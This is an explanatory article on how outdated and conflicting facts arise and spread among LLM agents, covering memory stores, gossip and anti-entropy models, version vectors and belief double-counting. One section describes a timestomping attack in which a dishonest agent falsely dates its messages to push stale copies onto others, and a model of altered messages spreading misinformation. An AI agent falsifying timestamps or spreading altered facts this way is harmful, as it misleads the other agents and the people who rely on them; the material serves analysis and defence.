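# Knowledge entropy in agent systems: how conflicting and outdated facts arise, spread and can be limited

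## What it means for agents to hold conflicting and outdated facts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. It calls tools, reads and edits files, queries databases, and may keep notes between sessions. When several agents work in a changing world, each builds its own record of it, and the records come to conflict with each other or all become outdated. Knowledge entropy in such a group is the disorder of its recorded facts.

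Suppose a company runs ten agents that fetch data from an outside mapping service. The service allows 100 requests a minute, and all ten agents have that limit in their notes. The provider then cuts the limit to 60. Some agents update their notes the same day, some a week later, and some never. An agent still using the old limit sends requests that the service refuses, or plans a job around a speed it can't reach.

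### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

The number 100 might be stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. If the provider's documentation was in the training text, the model may produce "100" without looking anything up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that a fact in the weights has no identifiable location, so an engineer can't delete it or trace it to the document it came from. The weights stay the same after the provider's announcement until someone trains the model again.

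The number may also be in the context, which is all the text the model can read at once: instructions, messages, the results of tool calls, and any notes the program has loaded. Context is temporary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of the coding agent Claude Code begins with a fresh one. A passage in the context also has no date or source unless someone wrote one in. Models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long context, so the right number can go unused even when it is there.

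An agent keeps information between sessions in a memory store, a set of notes outside the model that the agent reads back later. A store can be private to one agent or shared by several. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a system in which the model requests to view, create, edit or delete a file, and the surrounding application carries out the request. The model has a standing instruction to view its memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. An agent that reads a limit on Monday can therefore recall it in Wednesday's session only if it wrote the limit down.

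That file format doesn't require a date or a source. In one of the documentation's examples, an edit changes a favourite colour from blue to green, and the old value is lost unless the application keeps old versions. The documentation also advises deleting files that no one has accessed for a long time, which removes forgotten notes but not a wrong limit that an agent reads every morning.

Long sessions outgrow the context window, so many systems compact them by having a model replace the older material with a summary. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current practice, warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive compaction after its supporting material is gone. Other products, including Mem0 and LangMem, extract what appear to be lasting facts from a conversation and store each as a standalone statement.

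When there are only a few files, the agent can simply open them to read its notes. With a large store, the program usually turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the passages closest to the query. Closeness of meaning is a poor guide to whether a passage is current. For example, a query about the mapping service's limit matches the old note about as well as the new one. Ding and colleagues cite a measurement in which standard retrieval over changing knowledge returned stale facts 15 to 40 percent of the time. AAIF notes that a system can fetch exactly what it stored and still act on outdated information.

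### Stale, conflicting, or never true

People use "wrong memory" for several faults that need different repairs.

A *stale fact* is a statement that was true when the agent recorded it and has since stopped being true. The note "100 a minute" goes stale at noon on Tuesday without anyone touching it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition for things an agent reads through a tool. Let $o_i$ be the content the agent got by reading a resource $R$ at step $i$, and let $C^j$ be the context just before a later step $j$. Then

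$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

In words, the old reading is still in the context, and reading the resource again would return something else.

The definition assumes that $o_i$ was a faithful copy when it was recorded. That holds for the raw output of a tool, but a note that a model wrote afterwards may fail the test because it was *never true*. Suppose one agent misreads the provider's price table and writes down 80, which is the limit for a different plan. Re-reading the source shows that both 80 and 100 are wrong. The agent with 100 read the source correctly and needs to refresh its value, but the 80 came from a bad extraction, and whatever caused that error may have caused others too. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the statement's *provenance*, which is where it came from, when, and which other statements it rests on.

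A *conflict* is a pair of recorded statements that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. "The limit was 100 on Monday" and "the limit was 60 on Wednesday" are compatible, but without the dates they contradict each other. In an *implicit conflict*, the contradiction is not stated and has to be inferred. For example, an agent might have an older note giving the limit as 100 and a newer one saying that the company has moved to the provider's basic plan. If the basic plan allows only 60, the newer note makes the older one false, but a program that compares notes word by word will miss the conflict.

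*Divergence* means that different agents hold different versions of one fact. Divergence can easily occur without error, and error without divergence. On Wednesday, all ten agents might still hold 100, so every record is stale but none conflict. If one agent holds 60 and another holds 80, their records conflict, though neither is stale. If all ten copied the 80 from a single bad note, all their records are wrong even though they are neither stale nor in conflict.

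Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, make similar distinctions for groups of agents that share a store. "Stale propagation" occurs when, for example, one agent updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. "Contradiction persistence" means that two incompatible preferences both stay retrievable, and "provenance collapse" means that a fact has lost its writer, source and timestamp. They also list leaks of private data, which are a separate problem. They have no category for statements that were false from the start, although provenance collapse makes these hard to find. In their design, every write includes the writing agent, the content, who may see it, its place in time, and its provenance. Ding and colleagues note that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly.

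### How the versions part

The ten agents can come to hold different facts without any of them making a mistake. The routing agent read the documentation on Monday and recorded 100, while the reporting agent read it on Wednesday and recorded 60. Both values were correct when recorded. Liu and colleagues describe tool results as snapshots, which show the source at one moment. The source can change immediately afterwards. If neither agent checks the documentation again, their records will differ indefinitely.

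A conflict between facts lasts longer when agents keep private copies. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares agents to processors and distinguishes two basic memory layouts. In shared memory, all agents use one pool. In distributed memory, each agent owns its notes and synchronises them selectively. Yu and colleagues expect divergence to be common in the distributed layout unless someone manages it. Most real systems mix the two. In the example, the reporting agent writes 60 in its own file, so the other nine agents don't get the update. An O'Reilly article, which calls for some caution because it also promotes the database MongoDB, explains that agents cannot see what another agent does not explicitly communicate. Even when the reporting agent shares its findings, its report may leave out the new limit.

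Hardware designers met this problem decades ago, because each core of a processor keeps its own quick-access copies of data from main memory. They addressed it with *invalidation*, which marks a stored copy as no longer current. *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts one such scheme, the MESI protocol, to agents. Under MESI, every copy is in one of four states: modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. A core whose copy is invalid must fetch a fresh one before using the data. In the version for agents, a shared store holds the canonical text, and each agent receives a notice over a message channel when its private copy becomes invalid.

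According to Liu and colleagues, existing agent runtimes often have no way to tell an agent that a fact it holds is no longer valid. In their online shop example, an agent reads a configuration file in which orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no. The mapping service is a harder case because its provider is a separate company with no connection to the agents' message channel, and it may announce the cut in an email that no agent reads.

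Liu and colleagues tested how a missed invalidation affects an agent's answers. In each of 40 question-answering tasks, the agent read a document containing an altered sentence, and the test program restored the original sentence immediately afterwards. The agents could have reopened the file. With no warning of the change, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 tasks correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the documents never changed. Because the test always changed a sentence that the answer depended on, right after the agent had read it, the results show how much harm a missed invalidation can do but not how often one happens in ordinary work.

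An agent can also receive a correction without updating the conclusions it drew from the old fact. Suppose an agent used the old limit of 100 a minute to work out that the nightly import of 6,000 records takes an hour, and saved that in a separate note. Someone then corrects the limit to 60 a minute. The import now takes 100 minutes, but the note doesn't mention the limit, so a search for "100 a minute" won't find it. Ding and colleagues argue that removing a record should reach everything derived from it, including summaries and cached prompts. Only 66 of the works in their survey deal with forgetting, while 269 deal with retrieval.

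Summaries also do damage by dropping the context around a fact. Suppose the routing agent's original note was "Limit appears to be 100 a minute, from the documentation page on Monday; provider says it is under review." After compaction it may be "Limit: 100 a minute," without the date and the doubt that would have prompted a second look. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, explains that this is the normal result because designers tune memory systems for short notes that still answer the question, and the answer doesn't need hedges, attributions or dates. *FACTWASH* (2026) adds that checks of factual accuracy won't catch the loss, because the claim itself is still right.

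There is a general limit behind this. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states it with an inequality from information theory. If $X$ is the original text, $Z$ a summary made from it and $A$ the answer to some future question, then

$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A summary can never tell more about the answer than the original did. It may tell just as much, if whoever writes it happens to keep the right details, but at the time of writing nobody knows what the question will be. A compacted summary is also a new text in a different voice, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) stresses, and the rewording can shift what reads as settled.

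Kwon measured the loss with 60 claims, each accompanied by a marker of its status, such as "unconfirmed". A model compressed eight notes at a time into either 25 or 12 words. When the marker was in brackets after the claim, it survived in 14.4 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 40.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the same information was in labelled fields for source, certainty and date, the figures were 30.3 and 56.1 percent. Kwon chose these small word budgets because the strongest model had lost nothing under looser ones, so the rates describe what happens when space is very short. At 25 words, Haiku stored 28 percent of the bracketed claims as plain fact. This is worse than dropping them, because an agent with no record of a limit goes back to the documentation, but an agent with an unconfirmed limit recorded as fact doesn't.

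An agent's memory can both lose a hedge and miss a correction. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, on constructed sessions in which someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, is an administrator. When the conversation later mentioned that she had lost the role, both products updated their notes. In four other sessions, the change came up only in a separate session that the store never received. In all four, both products kept a flat statement of Alice's promotion with no indication of its age, and an agent relying on it granted 69 percent of her access requests with one product and 75 percent with the other. Four constructed sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but the sequence is the same as in the routing agent's case, where a remark was once true and the correction went elsewhere.

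A shared store removes the private copies, but an agent can still overwrite a newer fact with an older one. Say the routing agent reads the old limit of 100 at 11:58 and spends ten minutes composing a planning note. At 12:05 the reporting agent writes the new limit, 60, to the store. At 12:08 the routing agent finishes and writes 100. If the store keeps the last write, it now holds the outdated limit. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, treats agents' use of shared state as long operations that read, generate and then write, and calls one of four ways they can go wrong "stale-generation". Khan specified all four in TLA+, a formal language for concurrent systems, and a model checker produced a failing sequence for each.

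Only months earlier, Yu and colleagues had written that nobody had formally defined consistency for the memory of several agents. They split the problem into the order in which writes become visible and how an agent should handle records that conflict in meaning. Khan's model precisely defines much of the ordering problem. Conflicts in meaning are harder to formalise because two notes can contradict each other without naming the same thing.

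To guard against writes that arrive in the wrong order, Anthropic's interface for memory stores lets a writer attach a hash, a short fingerprint of the content it last read. The store applies the update only if the current content still has that fingerprint, which would block the routing agent's late write of 100. But the check covers only the order of writes, so if the first agent had written 80 by mistake, it would protect that value too. Filters can also interfere with each other. In a live memory service, Margalit and colleagues found that a step meant to block near-duplicate notes could reject a contradictory note before the service had checked it for contradictions. This can happen because contradictory notes, such as "The limit is 60" and "the limit is 100", can have nearly the same wording.

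### Measuring disagreement and staleness

A bad write to a shared store can end disagreement among agents. If ten agents read that entry, for example, they all get the same wrong number. Any measure of disorder in a group's knowledge has to account for agents that agree on something false.

The term "knowledge entropy" has no settled meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, use it for a property of a single language model. They treat certain layers of the model as a bank of memory vectors, average how strongly each vector contributes across a body of text, turn those averages into proportions, and add up the entropy of the proportions layer by layer. A high value means that the model draws on many vectors rather than a few. In two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, the value fell steadily during pretraining,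 the first stage of training on general text, and versions from later in pretraining were worse at taking in new facts and forgot more of the old ones. The measure describes the model's weights, so ten agents running on the same model have the same knowledge entropy in this sense, whatever their notes contain.

Other uses of "entropy" are looser or narrower. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) computes a "belief entropy" within one agent's memory, and the agent discards new material that scores above 1.4. Du and Zhao, in *Entropic Memory*, use the entropy of numerical representations of notes to help decide which notes to keep. Ding and colleagues use "silent-entropy" as a metaphor for disorder that builds up as an agent works. None of these uses compares what different agents hold.

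For a group, the natural choice is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, taken over the versions of one fact. If $p_k$ is the share of agents holding version $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

measured in bits. On Tuesday evening seven agents hold 100 and three hold 60, so

$$H = -(0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3) \approx 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

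On Tuesday at one minute past noon, all ten agents held 100. This single version had a share of 1, so the entropy was zero ($\log_2 1 = 0$), even though every agent was wrong.

| Versions held after the cut to 60 | Entropy (bits) | Agents with a stale value | Agents with a never-true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hold 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Seven hold 100, three hold 60 | 0.88 | 7 | 0 |
| Five hold 100, five hold 60 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
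| Three hold 100, seven hold 60 | 0.88 | 3 | 0 |
| Ten hold 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six hold 100, three hold 60, one holds 80 | 1.30 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten hold 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

From top to bottom, the first five rows show the correct fact spreading. The number of stale agents falls throughout, while the entropy rises to a peak at the halfway point and then falls. An engineer watching only the entropy on Tuesday afternoon would conclude that things were getting worse, just as they had started to improve. The formula also gives the same result for seven agents with the old fact and three with the new as it does for three with the old and seven with the new, because it uses only the shares and ignores which version is right.

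Disagreement and staleness therefore need separate measures and different evidence. Anyone who can read all ten agents' notes can compute the entropy, provided they decide what counts as the same version ("60 a minute" and "one a second" are different strings but the same limit when planning a long job). Because the agents didn't check the provider's current limit, someone has to look it up to count how many of them are stale.

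Counting stale agents treats every outdated copy alike. A finer measure is *version age*, the number of updates an agent's copy is behind the source. If the provider cuts the limit again, to 40, an agent holding 60 is one update behind and an agent still holding 100 is two behind.

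## Mathematical models of how old copies spread and persist

The mathematics of outdated copies began with replicated databases, in which many machines keep copies of the same records. In the 1980s Xerox ran a directory service called the Clearinghouse on several hundred servers around the world. When someone changed an entry on one server, the change had to reach the other servers holding that entry. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; first presented in 1987) analysed several ways of delivering such changes.

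### Spreading an update by random exchange

Each Clearinghouse server mailed its changes to all the others. This was fast, but mail could get lost, and a server might not have a complete list of the others. The Clearinghouse therefore also ran a repair process called *anti-entropy*. Every entry had a name, a value and a timestamp. At regular intervals each server picked another at random, the two compared entries, and the value with the later timestamp replaced the older one. "Entropy" here is a figure of speech for disorder among the copies, and the process doesn't involve calculating Shannon entropy.

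An update spreads through these exchanges like an infection. If servers only push updates to one another, an update that starts on one of $n$ servers reaches all of them in about $\log_2 n + \ln n$ rounds, plus a constant. That is about 17 rounds for 1,000 servers, and 10,000 servers would need fewer than six more.

The last few servers are the slow part, and for them it matters who starts the exchange. Let $p_i$ be the share of servers still without the update after round $i$. If each server pulls, meaning that it asks a random partner for news, it stays uninformed only when the partner is uninformed too, so

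$$p_{i+1} = p_i^2.$$

If 10 percent of servers lack an update and each server pulls from another chosen at random, 1 percent lack it after one more round and 0.01 percent after two. With pushing, an uninformed server has to wait until an informed one happens to choose it, so the share falls more slowly, to about 4 percent and then 1.6 percent.

Comparing whole databases takes a lot of resources, so Demers and colleagues also studied "rumour mongering", in which a server passes on only its recent updates and stops passing on each one after $k$ contacts with servers that already had it. In a simulation with 1,000 servers, 18 percent never received the update when $k$ was 1, compared with 0.12 percent when $k$ was 5. Because an update can always miss some servers, they recommended running anti-entropy occasionally as a backup.

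Repair can also overload the network. When an anti-entropy exchange in the Clearinghouse found a disagreement, the system originally mailed the correct value to every server. For a part of the directory held on 300 servers, this could produce 90,000 messages a night, and mail, file transfer and name lookup all broke down. Xerox had to switch off the extra mailing.

Deleting an entry is harder than changing it. Suppose the ten agents from the mapping example synchronise their notes by anti-entropy, and one agent deletes its note about the limit because the company has stopped using the mapping service. At the next exchange, its partner still has the note. A deleted note looks the same as one that was never received, so the exchange copies the note back to the first agent. Demers and colleagues call this resurrection.

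Their remedy is a *death certificate*, a timestamped record that the entry is gone. It spreads like any other update and removes each older copy it meets. Servers can't keep every certificate forever, and any old copy that remains after they discard the certificate can spread again. A simple rule is to discard certificates after a fixed time, such as 30 days. It works better if a few randomly chosen servers keep "dormant" copies after the rest have discarded theirs, and spread the certificate again if an obsolete entry turns up. Demers and colleagues estimated that this would extend the Clearinghouse's protection from 30 days to several years in the same storage space. But if the network grows so large that a certificate takes longer to spread than most servers keep it, old entries keep reappearing, and the traffic needed to remove them slows the spread of certificates further.

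### Telling an older copy from a conflicting one

Anti-entropy provides *eventual consistency*. *Eventually Consistent* (Vogels, 2009) defines this as a guarantee that if an item receives no new updates, all reads will eventually return its last updated value. The time this takes is called the "inconsistency window". The window has no maximum length unless we assume that nothing fails, and the last value written may not be true.

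The routing agent's late write shows the difference. The agent saved the old limit of 100 at 12:08, three minutes after the reporting agent recorded 60. If each agent kept its own copy and synchronised by keeping the value with the latest timestamp, anti-entropy would spread the outdated limit until all ten agents held the same wrong value.

Parker, Popek and colleagues (1983), in *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems*, detect conflicting copies of a file by attaching a *version vector* to each copy, which lists how many updates each site has made to it. If two vectors differ and one is at least as large in every position, it *dominates* the other, and its copy can replace the older one. If neither dominates, each copy contains an update that the other lacks, and the two conflict.

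Call the routing agent A and the reporting agent B. A writes the original note, so its vector is $\langle A{:}1, B{:}0\rangle$, and B takes a copy. There are two ways the story can go:

| What happens next | A's vector | B's vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B changes 100 to 60, and A does nothing | ⟨A:1, B:0⟩ | ⟨A:1, B:1⟩ | B's dominates, so A's copy is older |
| B changes 100 to 60, and A saves 100 again without seeing B's change | ⟨A:2, B:0⟩ | ⟨A:1, B:1⟩ | Neither dominates, so the updates are concurrent |

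"Concurrent" means neither writer had seen the other's update, even if the clock times differ by minutes. Someone still has to decide which value is right. The reconciled note gets a vector at least as large as both, here at least $\langle A{:}2, B{:}1\rangle$, so it replaces both copies from then on.

Version vectors compare the histories of copies and ignore their contents. Parker and colleagues give the example of a bank balance of $20 million that two disconnected sites each reduce to zero. The two copies are identical, but their vectors correctly conflict, since someone may have withdrawn the money twice. With agents, this can cause false alarms, as when two agents separately correct 100 to 60 and appear to conflict although they agree. Failing to flag an error is more serious. If B reads the current note, misreads the price table and changes the limit to 80, its vector dominates and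 the false value replaces the others without warning.

### How far behind an agent's copy falls

Version vectors classify copies but don't show how outdated a copy typically is. Engineers measure that with the *age of information*. In *Deriving Moments in the Age of Gossip Process from Percolation*, Maranzatto and Ulukus (2025) trace this measure to work by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, published in 2012. If the newest information an agent holds left the source at time $u$, its age at time $t$ is $t - u$. This age grows over time whether or not anything has changed. A note of the mapping limit that was current on Monday at noon is 24 hours old on Tuesday at noon, even if the limit is still 100.

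Yates (2021), in *The Age of Gossip in Networks*, uses version age instead. If the source is at version $N_0(t)$ and agent $i$ holds version $N_i(t)$, this is

$$X_i(t) = N_0(t) - N_i(t).$$

In Yates's model, the source changes at random times and sends its current version to agents at random times. Agents also forward their copies to each other at random times, which is called gossip. An agent keeps an incoming copy only if its version number is higher than that of the copy it already has.

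To find the average age, consider any group of agents $S$ and the freshest copy held by anyone in it. Its version age rises by one whenever the source changes, which happens at rate $\lambda_{00}$. It drops to zero when the source sends the current version to someone in $S$, at rate $\lambda_0(S)$. When an outside agent $i$ sends its copy in, at rate $\lambda_i(S)$, the age becomes that of the freshest copy in the larger group $S \cup \{i\}$. In the long run the rises and falls must balance, so the average age $\bar v_S$ satisfies

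$$\bar v_S = \frac{\lambda_{00} + \sum_i \lambda_i(S)\,\bar v_{S\cup\{i\}}}{\lambda_0(S) + \sum_i \lambda_i(S)}.$$

Each group's age depends on the ages of groups one agent larger. The calculation therefore starts with the group of all agents, which has no agents outside it, and works down to a single agent.

Take two agents, and suppose the provider changes its limit once a month on average. Each agent gets the current limit from the provider every two months on average, and sends its copy to the other agent once a month. The two together hear from the provider once a month, so the freshest copy between them has an average age of $1/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12) = 1$ version. For agent A alone,

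$$\bar v_{A} = \frac{1 + 1 \times 1}{\tfrac12 + 1} = \tfrac43.$$

If the agents never exchanged copies, each would be $1/\tfrac12 = 2$ versions behind on average. Gossip lowers this average by two thirds of a version. However often the agents gossip, the average can't fall below 1, because they can't pass on a change that neither has received. In larger groups too, the rate at which the group as a whole receives updates from the source sets a minimum average age.

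Yates proved that on a fully connected network, where every agent can send to every other, the average version age grows as the logarithm of the number of agents, $n$. On a ring, where each agent sends only to its two neighbours, he found numerically that the average age is about $1.25\sqrt n$. The table shows the recursion's results when the source changes, the source sends a copy to some agent, and each agent sends a copy to another, all at the same average rate.

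| Number of agents | Average version age, no gossip | On a ring | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 7.5 |

The first column grows so fast because the source's fixed sending rate is spread over more and more agents. *Age of Gossip in Random and Bipartite Networks* (2024) shows that in other networks the age grows at least as fast as $\log n$ and at most as fast as $n$, if every agent divides the same total sending rate equally among its neighbours. The age on the ring grows more slowly than $n$ only because the source contacts agents all around it. Yates notes that it would grow in proportion to $n$ if the source sent to just one agent. A provider that emails a new limit to one agent would put the group in that position.

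### False timestamps and altered messages

The gossip results assume that version numbers and timestamps are accurate. *Timestomping Vulnerability of Age-Sensitive Gossip Networks* (Kaswan and Ulukus, 2022) examines how much damage one dishonest agent can do. The attacker marks everything the agent sends as new and everything it receives from other agents as very old. Other agents then accept its old copies, while it rejects their fresh ones and accepts updates only from the source.

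On a fully connected network, this one agent raises the average age from order $\log n$ to order $n$, the same growth as if the agents never communicated. With ten agents and the rates used in the table, their equations show the nine honest agents' average age rising from 2.8 to 7.2. These ages are in units of time, but the two measures agree when the source changes once per unit. Even an attacker that sends to only one agent can produce growth of order $n$, because that agent passes on the falsely dated copies.

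On a one-way ring the damage stays more local than in a fully connected network, where both good and bad copies spread faster. Agents within a distance of about $\sqrt n$ from the attacker hold copies with ages of order $n$, but for most of the others the age still grows as $\sqrt n$.

The attack depends heavily on the dishonest agent rejecting incoming copies. If it accepts even a small fraction of them, its own information stays fairly fresh, and on a large fully connected network the age returns to order $\log n$. False timestamps can also arise without an attacker. An agent that copies an old limit into a new summary under today's date sends one out, and a note that looks newer can mislead the agents that read it. The model suggests that such an agent does much less harm if it keeps accepting corrections. However, the analysis covers only timestamps set to the present or to zero, and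 a summary written on Wednesday from Monday's notes could easily carry a date in between. *Timeliness* (2023), a survey of such attacks, lists these intermediate dates as an open problem.

A copy can also be up to date but wrong, because its content changed as it spread. *Information Mutation and Spread of Misinformation in Timely Gossip Networks* (Kaswan and Ulukus, 2023) models a network in which the source always sends the truth, but each message between agents has a probability $p$ of changing on the way. The receiver can't detect the change, and the altered copy keeps its version number, so $p$ has no effect on version age. For example, if the current limit is changed to 80 in a message, the receiver's version age is zero but its value is wrong.

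Misinformation is most common at intermediate gossip rates. When agents gossip very little, they hear almost only from the source, so nearly everything they hold is true, though often outdated. When they gossip very often, a true copy quickly reaches everyone. One example has two agents, 90 percent of messages altered, and a source that changes and sends at the same average rate. The formulas give 81 percent true information when each agent sends two messages per source change, and 98 percent when each sends 100.

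The benefit of frequent gossip depends on the generous assumption that agents can recognize the true copy. When an agent receives a copy that differs from its own but has the same version number, the model has it keep the true one if either is true. Kaswan and Ulukus justify this with examples such as software, where a user can see which copy works better. An agent comparing "60 a minute" with "80 a minute" cannot tell which is true unless it contacts the provider. If agents cannot recognize the true copy, more gossip could just as easily spread the false one.

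### Does disorder in agent systems grow exponentially?

In the gossip models, age settles at an average that depends on how often copies spread and how often the source changes. By contrast, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Dexing Liu, 2026) proposes an "Entropy Principle" that disorder in systems of language-model agents grows exponentially unless an outside mechanism limits it.

The argument starts from 22 premises about agent systems, in six groups: the imprecision of language, transmission between agents, memory, task execution, feedback, and long-term change. Several match faults already described. These include the premises that updating one session's copy of a fact doesn't update another's, that small errors grow as they pass from agent to agent, and that agent systems have no natural way to get rid of accumulated errors. Liu argues that production systems satisfy all 22.

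The paper defines disorder after $t$ rounds of interaction as

$$S(t) = w_1(1 - C(t)) + w_2(1 - A(t)) + w_3(1 - K(t)),$$

where $C$ is the fidelity of messages between agents, $A$ is accuracy on tasks, and $K$ is the consistency of knowledge across sessions. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Unlike the Shannon entropy of versions held, $S$ counts error as well as disagreement, so ten agents that all hold the wrong limit can score badly. The claimed law is

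$$S(t) = S_0 e^{\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The definition and the law can't both hold indefinitely, because a weighted average of quantities between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, while an exponential with positive $\alpha$ eventually does. The paper's estimate of $\alpha$ for a five-agent system is 0.0046 per round. If $S$ starts at 0.1, it reaches 1 after about 500 rounds, when every message would have lost all its content and every task would have failed. At round 600 the formula gives an impossible value of 1.58.

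A bounded quantity can grow almost exponentially while it is small. For example, the number of servers that have received an update grows this way at first, then levels off as fewer remain without it. The law might therefore describe an early stage of growth. Showing that would require measuring $S$ over many rounds and comparing the exponential fit with curves that level off. Liu reports an $R^2$ above 0.95 for the exponential fit but no $R^2$ for a straight line or a levelling curve, either of which could fit a few rounds about as well.

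The premises don't imply exponential growth either. If every step loses some information and nothing restores it, disorder increases, but it could increase at any rate. Exponential growth requires the increase per round to be proportional to the disorder already present. The premise about errors growing between agents comes closest to this. But elsewhere the paper describes the observable error as a sum of small deviations, and a sum of similar deviations grows linearly.

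The paper's data on chains of agents point towards levelling off:

| Hops in the chain | Consistency (%) | Loss (%) | Added loss per hop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 87.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 74.1 | 25.9 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 5.7 |

The figures fit a simple rule in which each hop loses 13 to 16 percent of what is left. If the loss had instead kept growing by the factor seen between two and three hops, it would have been about 109 percent at five hops. Hops along a chain are not the same as rounds over time, but they are the clearest record of accumulation in the paper.

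Most of the more than 40,000 trials repeat short tasks, so they provide little evidence about growth over time. In one relay task, 87.40 percent of the key points survived in the 3,000-trial run and 87.36 percent in the 10,000-trial run. These results make the loss per handoff more certain, but they do not show that it increases as a system ages. A record of more than 200 consecutive sessions is more relevant for testing the law. Agents followed established rules 94 percent of the time in the first ten sessions and 61 percent in sessions 180 to 200. This is a real decline, but a straight line fits these two points as well as an exponential curve does.

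The numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives $\alpha$ as 0.0046, while the caption to the growth curves gives 0.040 for an unprotected system and 0.008 for one with all the safeguards Liu proposes. By those figures, the five-agent system in the text would decay more slowly than a fully protected one. Another premise is that more complex systems degrade faster. Corruption did rise from 72 percent with two workers to 98 percent with ten when several wrote to the same data at once, but it fell from 34 to 7 percent when some read while others wrote.

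The evidence supports the conclusion that unprotected handoffs lose information and that the losses add up along a chain, but not that errors always grow exponentially. Whether errors can leave the system also depends on its design, since anti-entropy removes old copies and rereading the source resets an agent's version age to zero.

### What the models assume about facts

The database and gossip models assume that copies come with labels. Demers and colleagues give every entry a unique name, and their algorithm compares only entries with the same name. Parker and colleagues give each file an "origin point", such as the time and place of its creation, that stays the same when the file is renamed. Yates assumes a version number on every copy. With these labels, a program can find two statements about the same thing and identify the newer one without understanding either.

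An agent's notes often lack both labels. "The limit is 100 a minute" and "we moved to the basic plan" have no name in common, so anti-entropy would copy both to every agent without resolving the implicit conflict. The note that the nightly import takes an hour depends on the old limit, but no version number connects them. Software can add some labels automatically. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the layer between agents and their shared memory stamps each write with its arrival time and provenance, so agents can't invent them. But a statement may be outdated by the time it arrives, and the routing agent's late note of 100 would still get the later stamp.

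Automatic merging can hide a contradiction by putting it in every copy, so that no copies differ. *AgentRoom* (2026) lets several coding agents edit their own copies of a workspace and merges the edits so that copies with the same edits are identical, regardless of the order in which the edits arrived. If one agent adds a line setting the rate limit to 100 and another adds a line setting it to 60, every copy can end up with both lines. *S-Bus* (2026) recommends this kind of merging only for text that accumulates, such as a log. A new rate limit has to replace the old one.

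Another approach uses failed predictions to detect outdated beliefs, so it needs no version number. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) models agents that each predict what they will observe next. If an agent's predictions are wrong by more than a set amount often enough within a recent period, it treats its picture of the world as contradicted and revises it. The paper measures how long a group takes to regain accurate beliefs after a disturbance and how long it then keeps them. An agent that sends 90 requests a minute under the old limit would soon see refusals it hadn't predicted, but one that never sends more than 40 would see nothing unusual and could keep passing the old limit to others.

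## Mathematical models of how agents combine beliefs and reach false agreement

In the gossip models, an agent that receives the same version of a note three times keeps one copy, so the repetition does no harm. But repetition matters when an agent treats each message as evidence. If an agent asks several others whether the mapping service has cut its limit, its confidence should depend on whether their reports are independent.

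### Counting one observation several times

Suppose a monitoring agent sees the service refuse a burst of requests. Such a refusal is four times as likely if the provider has cut the limit as if it hasn't, so the observation has a *likelihood ratio* of 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio. A planning agent that starts at odds of 1 to 1 should therefore move to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent that the limit was cut.

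Now suppose the monitoring agent tells three other agents, and each of them tells the planning agent. If the planning agent takes the three messages for three separate observations, it multiplies by 4 three times:

$$1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64.$$

Odds of 64 to 1 equal a probability of about 98 percent, although nobody has observed anything new. Over many such cases, the agent would expect to be wrong about 1.5 percent of the time but would be wrong 20 percent of the time.

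The extra confidence also makes the agent harder to correct. Suppose it then finds independent evidence that is 8 to 1 against a cut. If it had counted the burst once, its odds of a cut would fall to 4/8, a probability of 33 percent, and it would conclude that the limit probably hasn't changed. Because it counted the burst three times, its odds are still 64/8, a probability of 89 percent.

In the *rumour problem*, an agent mistakes reports that trace back to one source for reports from separate sources. *Probabilistic Multiagent Systems and the Rumor Problem* (Langevin and Valtorta, 2008) illustrates this with a dinner table so large that guests can talk only to their neighbours. The host starts a rumour in both directions, and the guest opposite hears it from both neighbours and takes them for separate sources.

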